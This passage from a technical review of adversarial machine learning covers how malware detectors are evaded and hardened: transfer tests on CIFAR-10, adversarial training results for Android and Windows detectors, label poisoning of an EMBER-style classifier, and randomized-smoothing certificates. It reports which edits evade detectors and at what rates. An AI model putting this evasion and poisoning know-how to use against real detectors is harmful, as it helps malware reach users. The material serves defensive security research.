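To measure this, they trained four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, but from different random starting weights. They took the difference between the four networks' average outputs for the original and modified images, and divided it by the typical difference in output between an unmodified image with the original label and one with the new label. A result near 1 means that the modification also changes the other networks' classification, and a result near 0 means that it hardly changes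 their output.

The table shows the results for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, by at most a small amount. The last column gives the share of successful attacks with a result below 0.10, which are the clearest bugs.

| Maximum change per colour value | Images still classified correctly | Successful attacks that hardly affected the other networks |
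|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks that made the smallest changes exploited errors peculiar to one network, while almost all those that made larger changes affected the other networks too. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting these bugs often takes a smaller change than exploiting predictive features, but that gradient-based attacks exploit the features when larger changes are allowed.

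Repeating the relabelling experiment supported the distinction. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples with random new labels classified 62.0% of unmodified test photographs correctly. When Crawford and colleagues built the examples not to fool the other networks, accuracy was 11.3%, close to guessing.

The bugs were also fragile. Small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of the examples built not to transfer, but for only 4.5% of the ordinary ones. A training method that favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss made bugs less common, reducing their share of successful attacks at the smallest budget from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not increase the size of the change needed to manipulate predictive features, which suggests the two weaknesses need different remedies.

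Neither kind of example corresponds exactly to an error caused by the finite sample. The four comparison networks learned from the same images as the network under attack, so a bug is an error that depends on random choices in training, such as the starting weights. An example that fools all the networks could exploit either a genuine pattern or an accident of their shared training set. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the second case is possible. In their model, when the training set is too small, a single perturbation for each class causes errors in every classifier that any algorithm could learn from that set.

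Separating the two would require networks whose training sets share no images. For malware, Biggio and colleagues came closer to such a test by training their surrogates on documents that were not used to train the detector, but the whole experiment used only 1,000 documents.

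## What changes when modified malware is added to the training set

If a detector misses modified malware because its training set contains nothing similar, then adding correctly labeled modified files should help it catch more files like them. It should do no better on files modified in other ways. Adversarial training, which keeps adding such correctly labeled files as the detector learns, can test both predictions.

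Modified malware needs no new labeling, because an edit that keeps a program's malicious function also keeps its label. The added files are chosen because the classifier gives them low malware scores, and they often come from regions that ordinary collection would hardly ever reach, so they are not extra draws from $p(x, y)$. If adding them reduces errors on modified malware, the lack of such samples contributed to those errors, but a larger ordinary training set might not have contained them either.

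### Training on the worst permitted version

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the files as collected. Adversarial training replaces each file with the permitted version that the detector handles worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{z' \in A_k(z_i)} \ell\big(y_i,\, g_\theta(\Phi(z'))\big)$$

$\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside $g$. The inner step keeps the detector fixed and searches for the version with the highest loss, which for malware means the lowest score. The outer step then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the versions found. Adjusting $\theta$ changes which versions have the highest loss, so the search has to be repeated.

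The earlier keyword example shows what one added sample can do. With $b=-0.1$, an adversary evaded that kernel detector by raising a malicious file's count from 4 to 8. Suppose the evasive version joins the training set as malware, with the same weight as the other files:

$$g(x) = e^{-0.25(x-4)^2} + e^{-0.25(x-8)^2} - e^{-0.25x^2} - 0.1$$

The score at a count of 8 rises from −0.08 to 0.92. At 12 it is still −0.08, so the adversary now needs eight additions instead of four. Another round would add the file with a count of 12 and raise the count needed to evade detection to 16. Each round raises scores only near the new sample.

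A linear classifier cannot change its scores for modified malware alone, because it has one weight per feature. Raising the weight of a benign string to catch modified malware also raises the score of every benign app that contains the string.

Early experiments on malware added modified samples without repeating the search for them throughout training. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes networks trained for one more round with 20, 100 or 250 modified samples. Some became harder to evade, but for some, adding more samples made errors rise again, to as much as 79%. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) then formulated the task as a min-max problem for binary features. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences on two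 malware datasets and found that all except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

### Why the worst version is hard to find

For an image, the inner step can follow the gradient and change every pixel slightly. Binary features can only switch between 0 and 1, and an adversary who may change 50 of 10,000 features has more than $10^{135}$ sets of features to choose from. No training run can try them all, so the inner step finds a version with a low score, which may not be the lowest.

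The search is even harder with real files. The map $\Phi$ has neither an inverse nor a derivative, as Doan, Yang and colleagues explain in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (2023), so a gradient in feature space does not translate into an edit to the file.

Modifying malware for training can take considerable time. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, report that changing an Android feature vector takes less than a tenth of a second, while a realistic change to an app takes over 200 seconds. Working out each edit's effect on the features in advance cut this to about one second, but one pass through the training data could still take 15 hours. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, calculated that one pass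 using a published attack on Windows programs would take about 31 years. They reduced this to between one and ten days by ending each search for modifications early, fixing slow code and running more than 140 searches at once.

Doan and colleagues avoid the problem by training on modified feature vectors instead of working files, using a dataset of more than 20 million samples. Their argument is that the permitted vectors include those of all working modified files, so the adversarial risk in feature space is an upper bound on the risk from working files. But the bound is low only if the detector correctly classifies every permitted vector, and training with a search that covers only some of them does not guarantee that.

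### Familiar and unfamiliar edits to Android apps

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 detectors to find out when adversarial training works, varying the data, the feature list, the type of classifier and the modifications used in training. They tested each detector with two realistic attacks that add code from benign apps: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the detector, and EvadeDroid, which does not.

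The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added to a neural network's detection rate under attack. The Drebin feature list is long, and few of its strings occur in any one app. The RAMDA list is shorter and denser. JSMA is a gradient-based method that changes feature vectors without checking that a working app could have them. The maximum number of features an attack could change was the same in training and testing, between 50 and 90 depending on the attack and the list.

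| Modifications used in training | Drebin list, gain against PK-Greedy | Drebin list, gain against EvadeDroid | RAMDA list, gain against PK-Greedy | RAMDA list, gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 61.0 |

On the Drebin list, training on realistic edits had a local effect, as predicted. A network that had learned to resist PK-Greedy became almost no better at resisting EvadeDroid, and vice versa, even though both attacks add benign code.

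The JSMA results fit this explanation less well. Many of those training vectors may not correspond to any app, yet they protected the network against both attacks. Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed in training and in the attacks, and found on the RAMDA feature list that protection carried over when the same features mattered in both. So a training sample can help against a file that is not close to it if both differ from ordinary malware in the same features, which is more likely when the feature list is short.

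Adding modified malware to the training set changed the neural networks' F1 scores on unmodified apps by at most 1.5 points. On the Drebin list, the score was 88.9 with ordinary training and between 89.0 and 90.4 after the training shown in the table. On the RAMDA list, it fell from 82.8 to between 81.3 and 82.6.

The F1 scores of linear detectors fell much more. With the Drebin list, training a linear support vector machine on changes made by PGD, a gradient-based method that makes stronger changes than JSMA, gained 46.1 points against PK-Greedy and 49.0 against EvadeDroid but lowered the F1 score from 86.1 to 72.6. Training on PK-Greedy's realistic edits kept the F1 score at 85.1 but gained only 9.7 and 0.6 points. This trade-off is expected when a detector gives every benign string a single weight.

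For decision trees, the detection rate under attack varied erratically with the budget. With the RAMDA list and PGD, it was 58.1% at a budget of 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. A single training run at one budget is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on trees.

### Familiar and unfamiliar edits to Windows programs

Lucas and colleagues further trained MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, on three kinds of edit: moving code within a program, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, and appending bytes. They then attacked 100 malicious programs that the network had not seen. The attacks that moved code or replaced instructions could run much longer than in training. The researchers reset each network's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a network could not look robust just by flagging more files.

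| Edits used in training | Evasion by moved code | Evasion by replaced instructions | Evasion by appended bytes | Unmodified malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| The kind tested, best network for each | 5% | 6% | 30% | 90–95% |
| Moved code only, average of four networks | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| All three kinds | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The third row compares modifications used in training with new ones. Training on samples with moved code also helped against replaced instructions, which involve similar changes to code, but helped much less against appended bytes. Training only on samples with replaced instructions helped little against moved code or appended bytes.

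Lucas and colleagues also tested the network trained on all three kinds against a mixture of edits absent from its training, such as renamed and added sections. It detected 49% of the modified programs, compared with 23% for the original network. Some of the edits occasionally broke the programs, so these figures are only rough estimates of detection rates for working malware.

Training on randomly edited malware did little to reduce evasion. Evasion by moving code fell from 90% to 78% after training on random edits, but to 13% after training on edits that followed the network's gradient. For appended bytes, it fell from 84% to 79% and 30%, respectively. Training on random replacement of instructions made no difference. The random samples had the right labels and came from the same kinds of edit, but few of them can have received a low score from the network. The training set needs samples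 like those an adversary would choose.

Training on more heavily modified malware sometimes made the classifier worse. When the training samples included appended bytes of up to 5% of the file size, detection of unmodified malware fell from 96% to 17%. Keeping false positives at 0.1% then required such a strict threshold that evasion was easier than before the training. Training with only 1% gave some protection against additions of up to 5%, with a smaller loss of detection.

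Programs that do not work can serve as training samples here too. Lucas and colleagues changed the most influential bytes in each file without keeping the file functional. Training on these files made all three kinds of edit less likely to evade detection, but detection of unmodified malware fell to 86%. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a later paper on training methods that require less computation, describes this shortcut as promising but far less effective.

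### A stronger attack on the same defences

All these detection rates depend on how well the attack searches for changes that evade the detector. In 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi showed how much this can matter by re-evaluating eight Android detectors with their attack for binary features. They changed feature vectors without building apps, so some of the evasions may not correspond to working apps.

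The table compares five of the eight methods. AT-rFGSM was trained on samples modified by one gradient-based attack, and AT-MaxMA on samples modified by a mixture of several. ICNN adds a second model to detect suspicious inputs. PAD-SMA has a similar design but uses adversarial training for both models.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Evaded within 10 changes | Evaded within 50 changes | Evaded with no limit |
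|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the malware, much as in the keyword example. A successful attack took a median of 4 changes against the ordinary network, 10 against AT-rFGSM and 30 against AT-MaxMA. But with enough changes, nearly every malicious app still had a version that evaded detection.

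Both classifiers were also vulnerable to older attacks. With no limit on changes, an attack closely related to the one used to train AT-rFGSM evaded it on 85.47% of samples, compared with 99.45% for the new attack. The older attacks' success rates against AT-MaxMA ranged from 32.76% to 92.56%, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on which attack the tester chose.

Adversarial training also greatly increases false positives, which makes detectors harder to compare. A detector that flags three times as many benign apps would probably catch more modified malware even without adversarial training. ICNN and PAD-SMA can be compared more fairly because they flag nearly the same share of benign apps. Within ten changes, the attack evaded ICNN on 94.75% of samples and PAD-SMA on 36.34%, so adversarial training very likely accounts for most of the difference. Still, a false positive rate of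 about 10% is a hundred times the maximum that Nguyen and colleagues set for products in use.

### Wrong labels in a sparse region

Modified malware can also enter a training set by accident. If the products that supply the labels miss it, they mark it as benign. Košťál and Jureček simulated this with their two collections of modified Windows programs, one labelled by malware family and the other by type. Their evasion rates against the standard EMBER classifier were 98.35% and 92.20%, respectively.

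They then trained new classifiers with EMBER's features and its method, an ensemble of decision trees, but on different data. They added varying amounts of modified malware and mislabelled some of it. When the training data contained no modified samples, 26.1% of the modified programs in a held-out part of the family collection evaded the classifier. That rose to 92.8% when mislabelled samples made up 0.5% of the training data.

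The F1 score on unmodified files was 0.9960 before and after. Ordinary testing would have shown nothing wrong.

The structure of decision trees helps explain how so few files can do this. A tree sorts files into groups, called leaves, and adds the same amount to the score of every file in a leaf. In a training set of 100,000 files, 0.5% is 500 files. Košťál and Jureček tried minimum leaf sizes of 50, 100 and 200, so 500 similar files could fill several leaves. If few other files reach those leaves, the added files carry nearly all the weight in the empirical risk there, despite carrying only 0.5% of it overall. They therefore determine the score in those leaves, while the rest of the tree hardly changes.

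Evasion in the family collection fell below 26.1% at almost every amount tested when at least 90% of the added samples were labeled correctly, but it rose above that level when 20% or more were mislabeled, even though most labels were still correct. A strict threshold could explain the rise. The study's cut-off for the original EMBER classifier was 0.871, and samples in a region where 80% are labeled as malware might well score below a cut-off that high.

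These results cover only the kinds of edits seen in training, since the same tools made the training and test samples. The family collection also has little variety. The classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection, so it had probably learned the peculiarities of a few families and may have been unusually easy to sway. In the more varied type collection, the evasion rate was 72.9% before modified malware was added to the training set, and adding it reduced evasion even when 20% of the added labels were wrong.

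### Hardening and updating together

A hardened detector also needs new training data to cope with temporal drift, the change in software over time. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) studied how the two kinds of training interact in seven Android detectors.

McFadden and colleagues first hardened the detectors over 15 rounds against a simulated adversary that could add code from benign apps. Afterwards this adversary evaded them on 9.9% of samples on average, and a different adversary with the same stock of code did so on 16.3%. When the detectors were hardened against the second adversary instead, that adversary still succeeded on 35.6% of samples, and the first one on 62.4%. The researchers attribute the gap to the wider range of modified apps that the first adversary had produced for training. For the detectors hardened against the first adversary, the average F1 score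 in the first month fell from 80.4 to 74.8.

The protection depended heavily on which code fragments the adversary could use. In another experiment, the modified malware in the training set contained code from only half of the fragments. The adversary succeeded on 8.7% of samples when limited to that half, and on 91.3% when it could use all of them. This is some of the clearest evidence that the benefit is local, because the adversary's type and aim were the same, but it could now use code that was absent from the modified malware in the training set.

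McFadden and colleagues then tracked the detectors for three years. For each detector they updated, they supplied correct labels every month for the 400 new apps it had classified with the least confidence. The adversary had full access to the original detector but received no new information afterwards.

| Training | Average F1 over three years | Successful evasions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
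| Ordinary, monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, updates that include modified samples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates recovered most of the performance lost to drift but undid part of the hardening, probably because the new apps came without modified versions. Fitting a detector to these apps rewards it for treating benign strings as evidence that an app is benign, a tendency that hardening had suppressed. Adding modified samples to each update preserved both the recovered performance and the hardening.

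The low evasion rates in the last three rows apply to an adversary that does not change its methods. One that adapted to the updated detectors, or collected new code, would probably evade detection more often.

### Certificates from random deletion

Adversarial training protects against the modifications that its search finds, while randomised smoothing offers a guarantee for every modification up to a certain size. A smoothed detector makes many random variants of a file, classifies each one, and flags the file if the share classified as malware reaches a threshold $t$.

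For programs, the variants can come from random deletion. The detector deletes each byte with probability $p$ and classifies what remains. The shortened copies only have to be readable by the classifier and never need to run. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that a shortened copy of file $z$ gets a vote for malware, and suppose an adversary inserts $k$ bytes to make $z'$. With probability $p^k$, all the inserted bytes disappear. The remaining bytes then have the same distribution as a shortened copy of the original, so

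$$h(z') \ge p^k\, h(z)$$

The detector still flags the modified file if $p^k h(z) \ge t$, which holds for

$$k \le \frac{\ln\big(h(z)/t\big)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes, classifies 95% of the shortened copies as malware, and uses a threshold of one half, the certificate covers any 128 inserted bytes, regardless of their position or value.

The certificate can also cover replaced bytes, unlike a monotone detector's guarantee for additions. If the adversary replaces $k$ bytes, applying the same deletions to the original and modified files gives identical copies whenever all the replaced bytes are deleted. The share of votes can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^k$, and in the example the certificate covers 119 replacements.

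This kind of guarantee needs no training samples near the modified file. Averaging stops the score from changing abruptly, because two files that differ in a few bytes produce mostly the same shortened copies. The detector can only estimate $h(z)$ from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. It also doesn't cover files that the smoothed detector already misses.

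The guaranteed size is small compared with realistic changes. The smallest limit that Lucas and colleagues set for moved code and appended bytes was 1% of the file, which allows 5,243 added bytes in a 512-kilobyte program. To certify that many with the same vote share and threshold, the detector would have to delete all but about 64 bytes of the original program on average, and it could then hardly tell malware from benign software.

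If the operator reduces false positives by requiring 90% of the votes instead of half to flag a file, the certificate shrinks further, from 128 inserted bytes to 10 in the example. One of the tools that Košťál and Jureček used added far more than that, increasing the size of programs in the type collection by more than 1,000% on average.
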